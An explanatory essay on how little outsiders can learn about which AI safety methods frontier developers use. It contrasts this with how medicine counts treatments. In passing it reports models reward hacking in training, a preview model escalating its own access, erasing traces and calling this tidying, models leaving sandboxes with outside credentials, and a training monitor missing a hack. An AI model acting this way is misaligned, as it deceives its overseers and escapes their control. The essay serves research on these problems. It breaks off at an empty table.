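# Confidential AI training and the difficulty of knowing which safety methods are used

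## How frontier models are trained and what it means to use a safety method

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These companies, along with universities and nonprofit groups, publish a lot of research on safety methods, which are techniques a developer can apply while building or checking a model to reduce harmful or unintended behaviour. The companies publish much less about their training pipelines, the full sequences of data preparation and training stages that produce their released models. An outsider can therefore read a paper on a promising safety method and still not know whether it was used on any released model.

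Uptake, meaning the share of developers that used a given method or the share of released models on which it was used, is unknown. Companies give commercial and security reasons for the secrecy. Anthropic, for instance, redacted its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 wherever it judged that the text would aid misuse or expose proprietary information.

### The stages of training

Work on a large language model starts with collecting text. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the released model and its safety tests, lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Anthropic cleaned the data with methods that included removing duplicates and "classification", or sorting documents by type.

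The next stage is pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. The resulting model has broad knowledge, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, it may produce harmful output or fail to follow instructions.

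Everything after that is post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour through examples and rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, staff assemble examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task is set in an "environment", which consists of instructions, the scoring rule, and often a workspace such as a simulated computer. The scoring rule, called the reward function, might be a short program that checks whether code passes its tests, a second model that grades the attempts, or a signal that developers derive from human preferences between answers.

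Scoring rules rarely capture everything their designers wanted. When a model finds a way to score well without doing the job properly, researchers call it reward hacking. Anthropic saw this while training Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password. This encouraged the model to guess common ones such as "admin123", and the habit carried over to other computer tasks. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use environments and flagged around half because they either rewarded hacks or made them easy.

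Staff test saved copies of the model, called snapshots, throughout post-training and before release. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 included about 4,100 sessions in which another Claude model probed the new one in simulated situations. Outside evaluators also test some versions.

Training stages do not follow a strict sequence, so a developer can add a safety method late, after seeing how the model behaves. During early internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, Anthropic staff saw it take actions such as escalating its own access and doing destructive cleanup. They then added RL environments that penalised this behaviour, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for the model.

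Public information about who inside a company can see each stage of training is incomplete. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits which employees can see sensitive algorithms and where they can discuss projects. Anthropic seems more open internally, at least with its written risk assessments, since it made the redacted passages of the Opus 4.6 report broadly available to its technical employees. Anthropic also engages crowd workers through outside platforms to supply some of the human judgements used in post-training, and these workers presumably see little beyond the items they judge.

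RL may be the hardest stage to survey. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the nonprofit safety group Redwood Research, suggests that many groups at Anthropic build environments in parallel and that nobody is directly responsible for checking all of them for a given mistake. Redwood calls its own suggestion wild speculation. If it is right, an employee who knows that the company uses a method may still not know how much of the training it was applied to.

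### Six safety methods

A developer can intervene earliest by filtering the training data. This means removing hazardous material, such as texts useful for building biological weapons, before pretraining so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the pretraining data of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and sharply cut their knowledge of biological threats without hurting their general knowledge. The protection also held up well against attempts to train the knowledge back in. Later work cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more computing, though the durability of filters in specialised biological models was still untested when the 2026 study began. The Frontier Model Forum notes that filtering is limited because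 much of the hazardous material is also useful to medicine and security, and because a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless parts.

During post-training, a developer can train a model on written principles for how it should behave. An AI system uses the principles to give feedback on the model's answers. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI, and OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Anthropic reports that it aimed Mythos 5.1's post-training at the values in its published constitution.

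A third method is to keep the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act, hidden from the reward function. Safety staff read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If the reward function also has access to it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and the text then loses its value as evidence. The method is easy to get wrong. A technical error exposed the reasoning to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes.

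Inoculation prompting changes the instructions a model sees during training. If some training tasks reward a shortcut and the developer cannot fix them all, the developer adds a line to those tasks telling the model that the shortcut is allowed, or even asking for it, and removes the line when people use the model. The developer hopes the model learns to take shortcuts when told to, rather than in general. This matters because learning such shortcuts, known as reward hacking, can lead to other misaligned behavior. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack their rewards also became more misaligned on broader tests, while models trained with inoculation prompts scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

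Scanning training runs means having classifiers or other models read RL episodes and flag the ones that look like cheating. Anthropic tested its scanner for Mythos Preview on realistic hacks and found that it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a severe alert. The scanner missed one hack because an inoculation prompt, which is itself a safety method, had described the behaviour as permissible.

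The last of the six comes close to the finished product. Activations are the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and researchers can partly translate them into human concepts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it a permission it should not have had, then erased the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Its activations showed representations that researchers had linked to "concealment". Anthropic again drew on monitoring during training and on interpretability research (the study of such internals) for Claude Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

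### What "is it used?" can mean

Someone who asks whether developers use one of these methods could be asking any of five things:

1. Has anyone tried the method in research?
2. Has a developer used it in a named, released model?
3. At which stage of that model's pipeline?
4. On what share of the training?
5. With what effect?

It is easy to confuse researching a safety method with using it. The Frontier Model Forum's report, for example, covers mitigations "being employed or researched" by its members, a phrase that includes both a method in a product used by millions and a small experiment.

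Inoculation prompting is a good test case because the public record on it is unusually full. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on examples containing a fault. In one experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to the visible test. The model learned to cheat the same way when the prompt used during training was ordinary, but it cheated less and solved more problems correctly when that prompt openly asked for code that would pass only that test. Two of the four prompts left it better than it had been before training, even though every training example was a hack. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

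The prompt's effectiveness could depend on its exact wording. In the sycophancy experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it far less effective.

All of this answers only one of the questions, whether somebody has tried the method. Wichers and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left RL, where reward hacking arises in production, to future work. Their experiments give no evidence of whether Anthropic had adopted the technique, although some of the researchers worked there or in its fellowship programme.

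The evidence came about six months later, when Anthropic wrote in the risk update for Mythos Preview that it used inoculation prompting as a "backup mitigation" against bad habits spreading from training. This confirms that the method was used on a named model, though one that Anthropic had held back from public release. The hack that the scanner missed suggests that the prompts were present in RL, but this is an inference. The update's account of the method doesn't give the share of training that used it. Anthropic could have included a figure, since the same document gives one for the chain-of-thought error.

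Anthropic wrote only that the method "helps protect" against the spread of misbehaviour, and the discussion includes no comparison with a version of the model trained without it. An outside paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports that models fine-tuned with inoculation prompts can still misbehave under certain system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so a method might look effective on ordinary tests and partly fail in use.

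### Methods that never reach a journal

Papers can also mislead by omission, because a company may be using a method it has never published. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that frontier developers keep at least some of their safety research internal. Its author is confident that they do this but far less sure why.

The evidence consists of personal accounts that do not all agree. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on existential risk is published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback against publishing work that drew attention to such risk. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers described more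 freedom to publish and said the effort of writing a paper was one of the main limits. These accounts are few and predate Anthropic's long risk reports of 2026, but it would be surprising if they were all wrong that some safety work goes unpublished.

The essay coins the term "safety hoarding" for withholding research out of commercial interest. A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to have a head start when regulation tightens. It might also withhold a method that works but costs too much, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it on its own models. One commenter doubted that the reputational motive applies to catastrophic risks, because they affect everyone and a customer therefore has little reason to pay one supplier extra to reduce them. The author replied that everyday reliability and catastrophic safety often overlap.

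The author thinks more mundane explanations probably account for most of the unpublished work. Teams are busy, and a series of small engineering improvements is not enough for a paper. Some findings should arguably stay private, such as working attacks on released models or safety techniques that would also make a competitor's model more capable.

For anyone estimating uptake, developers' reasons for not publishing matter less than the bias they produce. If developers hold back expensive methods and never write up the routine engineering that goes into every model, the published literature is a skewed sample of what they know and do, and counting papers will not correct for that. Researchers outside the companies have to guess which problems the developers are already working on. The essay's author worries that they will duplicate some work and neglect other problems because they mistakenly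 assume a company is working on them.

The same ignorance makes it hard to explain a model's good behaviour. On a large family of coding environments, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cheated and got rewarded for it in about 0.06% of training episodes, against 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier Claude models it tested. The lower rate may be due to scanning and repairing environments, to the constitution, or to inoculation prompting, if Anthropic used it on this model. Anthropic cautions that each model trained on a different mix of environments, which may explain part of the difference. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same weights as Mythos, but separate safeguards send some requests to an older model, so a sensible refusal may not have come from Fable.

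Even a developer with full access to its own training process may not be able to determine what caused a change in a model's behavior. After several incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic investigated and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time, and hypothesized, with some supporting evidence, that updated RL and alignment environments were responsible. Anthropic could at least look up what it had changed between models, whereas an outside researcher who wants to know whether a published method contributed usually cannot establish that the developer used it.

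## How medicine finds out what doctors actually do

Medicine has a similar problem. A trial can establish that a drug works without showing how many doctors prescribe it, and doctors mostly see their patients in private. Yet health researchers can often work out what share of patients got a treatment, in which years and in which places. They rely heavily on billing records, which were created to get someone paid.

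### From a treatment to a countable record

Suppose a 60-year-old American woman has a heart attack (acute myocardial infarction). The hospital treats her and sends her home with a prescription for a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and so reduces the force on it. Staff record their findings and treatments in her chart. A coder translates the chart into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and the hospital sends these to her insurer as a claim, because the insurer will not pay without them. When she collects her pills, the pharmacy files a second claim that lists the drug, the date and how many days the supply should last.

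Both claims carry her membership number, so a researcher with access to the insurer's files can link them. The researcher counts her in the denominator because the hospital claim records a heart attack, and also in the numerator because the pharmacy claim shows she got the drug. Later claims show whether she returned to hospital, and death records show whether she died.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* describes one such count. It includes adults who left hospital after a heart attack between 1 July of one year and 30 June of the next, and adds up how many of the following 180 days their beta-blocker prescriptions covered. The count doesn't require asking doctors anything, but it can't distinguish pills that patients took from pills they left unused.

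The method is especially useful where one insurer covers a whole country. In *β-blockers after acute myocardial infarction in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, Su, Chang and colleagues (2019) used Taiwan's national insurance database to study people with this lung disease, who are less likely to get beta-blockers. They found 28,097 who were hospitalized for a heart attack between 2004 and 2013, and could then compare those on beta-blockers with those on another type of heart drug and those on neither.

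### Charts, registries and prescribing databases

An insurance claim contains little beyond what the insurer needs, so someone usually has to read the patient's chart to learn whether a doctor had a good reason to withhold a drug.

The best-known American study of what doctors actually do is *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (McGlynn, Asch and colleagues, 2003). The researchers telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas between 1998 and 2000, asked for written consent, and collected two years of medical records. Expert panels had already approved 439 indicators, each a specific thing that a doctor should do (or avoid) for a specific kind of patient. Twenty registered nurses, after two weeks of training, read the charts and recorded whether each patient qualified for an indicator and whether the patient got the care. Each chart took 50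 minutes on average. Even at one chart for each of the 6,712 participants, the reading would take about 5,600 hours.

The participants had received 54.9% of the care that the indicators recommended. The figure was 78.7% for cataracts and 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Doctors omitted recommended care far more often than they gave care that was unnecessary and potentially harmful (46.3% against 11.3%). When a second nurse re-read a sample of the charts, the two nurses' scores agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A bigger worry is that only 37% of eligible adults ended up in the results, and they were older, better educated and heavier users of health care than the rest.

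Registries avoid some of this labour because staff fill in a standard form when they treat each patient with a given condition. Beta-blocker use is a key indicator of quality in Riks-HIA, Sweden's register for acute coronary care. The register showed that the number of patients leaving Helsingborg and other hospitals with the drug fell between 2011 and 2015. For *β-blockers after myocardial infarction and 1-year clinical outcome*, Hagsund, Olsson and colleagues (2020) could then go back to the individual patients and look for the causes. A British study, *β-Blockers and Mortality After Acute Myocardial Infarction in Patients Without Heart Failure*, found that 94.8% of 179,810 survivors had received the drug.

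Prescribing databases hold less information about each patient but cover nearly everyone in a region. Olmastroni, Galimberti and colleagues (2022), in *Beta-blockers in post-acute myocardial infarction patients*, examined whether the first wave of COVID-19 had interrupted a routine treatment in Lombardy. They took heart attack admissions from the same three months of 2018, 2019 and 2020 and checked whether each patient had a first beta-blocker prescription within 30 days of going home.

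### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

The case for beta-blockers in the United States began with a randomised trial that ended nine months early because the benefit was already clear. Mortality was 7.2% among patients on the drug and 9.8% in the control group, according to *Good measures improve clinical care*, from the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of health care. Clinical guidelines then recommended the drug.

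Krumholz, Radford and colleagues (1998), in *National use and effectiveness of beta-blockers for the treatment of elderly patients*, studied what doctors prescribed to older heart attack patients at discharge. They used hospital charts from a national review, the Cooperative Cardiovascular Project. The charts let them exclude patients with a medical reason to avoid beta-blockers, such as asthma or a very slow heartbeat, and they still found that doctors were underusing the drug.

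In a second analysis of the project, Gottlieb and colleagues studied 201,752 patients, many of whom had complications. Only 34% left the hospital on a beta-blocker, according to the news summary *Beta blockers*. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports the team's estimate that wider prescribing could have prevented more than 19,000 deaths in this group.

That estimate assumes that people who took the drug survived more often because of it, which charts alone can't establish. In figures from Krumholz and colleagues, summarised by Huffman in *Tips from Other Journals*, one-year mortality was 7.7% with the drug and 12.6% without it, so the treated patients were 39% less likely to die. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, that figure fell to 14%. Most of the raw difference apparently came from doctors giving the drug to healthier patients.

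By then, insurers had begun counting beta-blocker prescriptions. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit organisation, runs a set of quality measures for American health plans called HEDIS. From 1996, HEDIS included the share of heart attack patients who got a beta-blocker prescription within a week of discharge. That share was about two-thirds at the start. By 2006 it was 98% for privately insured patients, 94% in Medicare managed care (public insurance, mainly for older people) and 88% in Medicaid managed care (public insurance for people on low incomes), according to MDedge's *Outpatient Use of Beta-Blockers to Be Measured*.

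On 8 May 2007 an NCQA committee voted unanimously to retire the measure. Thomas Lee, who co-chaired the committee, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the measure was "simply no longer needed" (quoted in the blog post *Three for the Road*, 2007).

Checking a week after discharge is an easy test, however. NCQA had also started asking plans how many patients were still on the drug six months later, and the early figures were around 70%. NCQA's *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After A Heart Attack* gives the national averages for this harder measure through 2022. They rose over the period, though NCQA warns that changes in the measure may account for part of the trend.

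| Source | Patients | Share with a beta-blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital charts, in *Beta blockers* | Older patients, including many with complications | 34% at discharge |
| HEDIS 1996, in MDedge | Members of health plans | About 67% within a week |
| Charts from 1998–2000, in McGlynn and colleagues | Adults in 12 metropolitan areas | 45% |
| HEDIS 2006, in MDedge | Privately insured, over 35 | 98% |
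| Six-month measure 2006, in NCQA | Members of commercial HMOs, a type of private plan | 72.5% |
| Six-month measure 2022, in NCQA | Members of commercial HMOs | 85.1% |

The first three figures describe roughly the same practice in the same country within a few years of each other, yet they range from a third to two-thirds. Much of the spread probably comes from the denominators. An analyst who keeps patients with asthma or heart failure in the count will get a lower rate than one who removes them, and members of a managed-care plan differ from a random sample of adults. A rate of uptake means very little unless the population, time limit and exclusions are specified.

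The HEDIS measure may have contributed to the rise to 98%, but the published figures don't include a comparison group of plans that NCQA left unmeasured, and guidelines were pushing doctors in the same direction. Trials of audit and feedback, in which someone checks clinicians' work against a standard and gives them the results, provide better evidence of what measurement does. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the 2026 edition of a long-running review, found 292 randomised trials up to June 2020. Among the 177 that compared feedback with a control group and counted whether clinicians followed the desired practice, the average gain was 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss.

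If 60% of patients were getting the right drug, feedback would typically raise this to between 63% and 66%. Earlier editions reached much the same conclusion. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* noted that three Cochrane reviews over ten years had all found small but potentially important improvements, yet researchers still did not know how to make feedback work better. In the 2026 review, feedback seemed to work best when it concerned the individual's own practice, compared that person with top performers, involved a respected colleague and included a plan of action. It also helped more where performance was poor to begin with. A rise of about 30 points in ten years is much larger than the typical effect of feedback, so something besides measurement probably contributed.

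The original trial predated modern emergency treatment for heart attacks, and several groups have recently tested beta-blockers again. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled individual data from five randomised trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally and who had no other reason to take the drug. After a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of those assigned to a beta-blocker and 8.3% of the others had died, suffered another heart attack or developed heart failure, according to the Goodfellow Unit's *Beta-blockers not effective after MI when ejection fraction is preserved*. The hazard ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.07, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

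The individual trials had different results. The limbic's *Conflicting data support selective approach to beta-blocker use post-MI* reported that REBOOT, with 8,505 patients, recorded slightly more events with beta-blockers than without them (22.5 against 21.7 per 1,000 patient-years), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Scandinavian trial BETAMI–DANBLOCK found a benefit, according to Radcliffe Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Cut MACE Risk Post-MI in Normal EF Patients*. Both trials included some patients with mildly weakened hearts, whom the pooled analysis left out.

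American health plans were meanwhile still tracking beta-blocker use. Arizona Care Network's *Persistence of Beta-Blocker Treatment After a Heart Attack* (2026), a tip sheet for its doctors, set out the six-month measure in June, seven months after the pooled analysis appeared. Good records showed that uptake was high, but they could not settle whether this was still a good thing, and it took new randomised trials to raise the doubt.

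### What the records miss

Medical charts omit some of the care that doctors give. In the study by McGlynn and colleagues, 85% of elderly participants said they had received a flu vaccination, but only 15% had one noted in any chart. The researchers used the patients' reports to correct for this, but they could not do so for most indicators. They estimated that another method of collecting data might have raised their scores by up to 10 percentage points. Among the ways of delivering care, which included medication and surgery, counselling and education scored lowest, at 18.3%. A doctor who tells a smoker to quit during a visit about a bad knee may not record the advice or bill for it, so this figure doesn't distinguish advice that doctors never gave from advice that nobody recorded. McGlynn and colleagues also cite a related study in which 6.4% of the care documented in charts was a false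 positive, meaning that the chart recorded care the patient did not receive.

A measure can fail almost completely for this reason. One HEDIS measure tracks whether a mammogram led to a documented assessment, in a standard format, within 14 days. The average commercial plan scored 2.7% in 2025, and at least three-quarters of the plans that reported scored zero, according to NCQA's *Proposed Measure Retirements for HEDIS MY 2027*. Presumably radiologists read the scans, but their assessments never reached the plans in a form the plans could count. NCQA proposed dropping the measure because nobody could interpret the results.

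Codes can also mislead researchers, because coders make mistakes and a code's meaning can change. The American billing code G0136 used to stand for an assessment of a patient's social circumstances, such as housing or food. NCQA's *Notification of Changes Memo MY 2027* explains that Medicare changed it in 2026 to an assessment of physical activity and nutrition. NCQA therefore had to remove it from a measure of social needs. A researcher who missed the change would have counted the new assessments as social ones.

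It is more troubling when records show nearly perfect compliance but patients do no better. In 2009 the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist for surgical teams appeared to cut deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%, and hospitals around the world adopted it. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how many operations used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

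The researchers asked all 133 surgical hospitals in the province when they had introduced a checklist, got information on 130, and found 101 suitable for analysis. For each hospital, they compared the three-month period ending three months before the hospital introduced the checklist with the three-month period starting three months after. They took outcomes from the province's administrative data, which covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, and adjusted for differences in patients and procedures.

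The risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results. The confidence interval for deaths allows for a real and worthwhile reduction of up to about 20%, but it rules out anything close to the halving that the 2009 study reported.

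The hospitals reported their own compliance as 92% in the first quarter of reporting and at least 98% in every quarter after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the result under the hospital's name. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health considered 100% compliance unlikely, according to *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist.

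Urbach and colleagues also took this possibility seriously. They cited a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients there had much lower odds of death when the checklist was complete, although teams may well skip it in the emergencies where patients are most likely to die. The other possibility is that the checklist does less than the early studies suggested. No randomised trial had tested it. Most of the studies that found large effects had combined it with team training or a broader safety system, and people may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

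The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the records show only a tick for each operation, not how the team used the checklist. In terms of the five questions about AI safety methods, Ontario seemed to have excellent information on whether hospitals used the method and on what share of operations, but it still could not explain why the expected effect did not appear.

### Could anyone count AI safety methods this way?

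Medical practice is visible because payers need itemised bills, everyone uses the same codes, there are many practitioners, somebody has the right to audit them, and researchers have access to the data. Frontier AI does badly on all five counts, though having few companies also has an advantage.

AI customers pay a subscription or a price based on how much text the model processes, and billing them doesn't require knowing whether the developer filtered the pretraining data. Each treatment a doctor gives creates its own transaction, whereas a developer trains a model before the first sale and then sells access to it repeatedly. A government or a large company could refuse to buy without a list of the safety methods used, but such lists aren't a routine part of paying for AI.

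Medical information that nobody needs for payment may go unrecorded. In 2025, the average commercial plan had no record of the preferred written language of 77% of its members, according to the NCQA figures that also cover the mammogram measure.

Shared codes would be difficult to write. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both train a model on written principles, and someone would have to decide whether they count as one treatment or two. The strength of inoculation prompting can depend on its wording. In one experiment by Wichers and colleagues, changing a single word in the prompt made it far less effective, and a yes-or-no code would record the strong and weak versions as the same. In medicine, committees settle such questions by writing definitions that specify the drug, the diagnosis and the number of days.

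The committees also keep revising their lists. NCQA's *HEDIS MY 2027* (2026) announced six new measures, changes to three others, and the possible retirement of ten. Yearly revision suits medicine, where a measure of one class of drug stayed useful for eleven years. But Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.2 between the spring and November of 2026. By the time a committee had agreed on how to define a technique, developers might have changed or dropped it.

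AI has far fewer developers and models than medicine has doctors and patients, which makes it harder both to protect secrecy by averaging and to learn whether a method works. HEDIS received data for 2025 from 396 commercial, 278 Medicaid and 667 Medicare plans, or 1,341 in all, and each plan pays for the work of many doctors, so a national average exposes none of them. If there were five frontier developers and a survey found that four of them used a method, competitors might be able to work out which one didn't. The pooled beta-blocker analysis needed nearly 18,000 patients to get a reasonably precise answer, while there are far fewer released models, and they differ from each other in hundreds of ways at once.

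Medical auditors have some power to obtain records. An insurer can ask for the chart before it pays, and Ontario's ministry could require hospitals to report. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* describes how, in Britain, a body acting for NHS England and the devolved nations commissions national audits of conditions such as stroke, cancer and diabetes. Legal powers over AI developers are newer, and no outside body routinely examines training records the way insurers examine charts.

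AI researchers have almost the reverse of the access that medical researchers have. The Ontario team got its outcomes from data that the province already held. The teams in Taiwan and Lombardy also worked from existing databases, and could link each treatment to the patient who received it. Anyone who studies AI can observe some outcomes directly, by questioning a released model and recording its behaviour, but the developer keeps the treatment record, meaning the record of which safety methods it used.

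A complete census would be much easier in AI than in medicine, however, because there are few developers. McGlynn and colleagues put thousands of hours into a sample and still reached only 37% of the people they wanted. A researcher could send every frontier developer the same questionnaire in an afternoon, with one form for each released model, and would not need sampling or statistical weights. In Ontario, 130 of 133 hospitals responded, which suggests that a near-complete response is possible when the questions are simple and a ministry is already asking similar ones.

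However, a single refusal could distort a census of this kind. If one of five companies declined to answer, a fifth of the field would be missing, and probably not at random, since a company that had skipped a method would have the most reason to stay silent. The answers, like the 98% in Ontario, would also be self-reports with a reputation at stake.

A form for each model would also leave out most of the detail that matters. A company that ticks "yes" for a method may have applied it to nearly all of its training or to very little, and if Redwood's guess about Anthropic is right, the person who fills in the form may not know which. The closer equivalent of a patient is a single training episode, of which each model has an enormous number. Developers can apparently count episodes when they want to. Anthropic's 8% figure for the chain-of-thought error in Mythos Preview is a rate like the ones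 health plans report.

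## What model cards and system cards say about training

Developers already fill in something like a form for each model, called a model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document covering its intended uses, training data and test results, with separate results for groups such as men and women. Ideally a card would cover the training data as fully as the test data, but if a company considered its training data proprietary, they asked only for basic details.

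System cards grew out of model cards once companies were selling general-purpose models, which have no single intended use and can fail in many more ways than a model built for one task, such as a smile detector. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card about the risks its testers had found. In the accompanying technical report, it declined to explain how it had built the dataset or trained the model, citing competition and safety. Later cards were much longer but still covered risks in more detail than training. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview was about 245 pages long, with 91 pages on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and 39 on whether the model might have interests that matter morally.

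### Detailed tests, brief training sections

The account of training data and process takes up about one of those 245 pages. One of its four paragraphs is about Anthropic's web crawler and another is about languages. Anthropic described post-training in a single sentence, writing that it was "substantial" and that the goal was behaviour in line with the company's constitution.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training even more briefly. Its training section has two paragraphs on the subject, which total about 110 words and contain no numbers. The first mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. The second explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to think before it answers, and that this helps it follow OpenAI's policies.

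That second paragraph also appears word for word in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from six months earlier, although OpenAI changed its training in the meantime. The overview of the Astra card credits the model's better alignment partly to improvements in "the composition of our pre-training data" and in how OpenAI graded the model during RL, but doesn't explain what changed in either.

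OpenAI describes its tests far more carefully than its training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts for length. It reports that every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lower an answer's score by 1.47 points in one version of the test and by 2.99, 3.92 and 0.20 points in the other three.

OpenAI also explains how it estimated the rate of misbehaviour in its staff's coding sessions. It took 54,218 past tasks, left each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn. Another model simulated the software tools they called. A monitor then graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. It flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, and Sol 73 times. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated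 ones. The model chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another company could build a similar test from this description, but the training section doesn't give enough detail to build a similar model.

The gap matters most when behaviour changes quickly. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed workspace the model is not supposed to leave. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last two releases were only about ten weeks apart. Yet in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major system cards, compared the new training summary with earlier ones and found "no meaningful differences".

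Part of the sevenfold drop from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 could come from the model recognising the test, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from a change in training by reading the training summary, because it hardly changes from one model to the next.

### Training information elsewhere in the cards

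Developers mention training throughout their cards, so anyone who reads only the training section will miss a lot. The alignment section of the Astra card has a paragraph on how OpenAI taught the model its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the section on prompt injection (hidden instructions in a web page or file meant to take over the model), OpenAI describes adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to trick the model and the model learns to resist.

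The passages on biology are more specific. OpenAI trained Astra's refusals on real user traffic and on synthetic and partly synthetic examples, some built around particular threat scenarios. It kept this training separate from that of its classifiers to make the two defences less likely to fail together. It also trained a second, stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for high-risk situations. For cybersecurity, it added environments built from real user sessions to teach the model to act safely as well as answer safely. It also included its rules for users under 18 in post-training.

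These passages establish that OpenAI used certain kinds of training on a named model, but they do not give each kind's share of the training and sometimes do not name the method. OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to "new robustness safety training techniques", which nobody outside the company can match to a published paper. The supporting evidence is good but limited. Half the attack prompts in one set of tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. But those results compare Astra with older models that differ from it in many other ways.

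Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has a section called "Monitoring of behavior during training" that runs to about two pages, roughly twice the length of the card's account of training itself. Two other sections cover the model's activations during RL and whether the model was aware of being graded without saying so.

Some of the most useful facts about training come from monitoring. The Mythos 5.1 card includes the rate at which the model cheated during training and the flaws in its computer-use environments. OpenAI has begun to publish comparable information. Its Astra card charts how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored. That frequency rose slightly during training and varied by dataset.

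The training sections of model cards and system cards mostly cover what the model did during training, and contain much less about what the developer did to it, which is the information needed to count safety methods. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed, even though its writers had a "lengthy system card" to consult. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic does disclose some methods, but it fairly summarizes how much an engineer could reproduce.

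### Six methods in the documents of two developers

The table below shows what OpenAI and Anthropic have written about the six safety methods for one model each. The OpenAI entries come from the Astra card. The Anthropic entries come from the Mythos Preview card, except for those on the chain of thought and inoculation prompting, which come from Anthropic's separate risk update for the same model. "Vague" means that the wording would fit whether or not the company used the method.

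| Method | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
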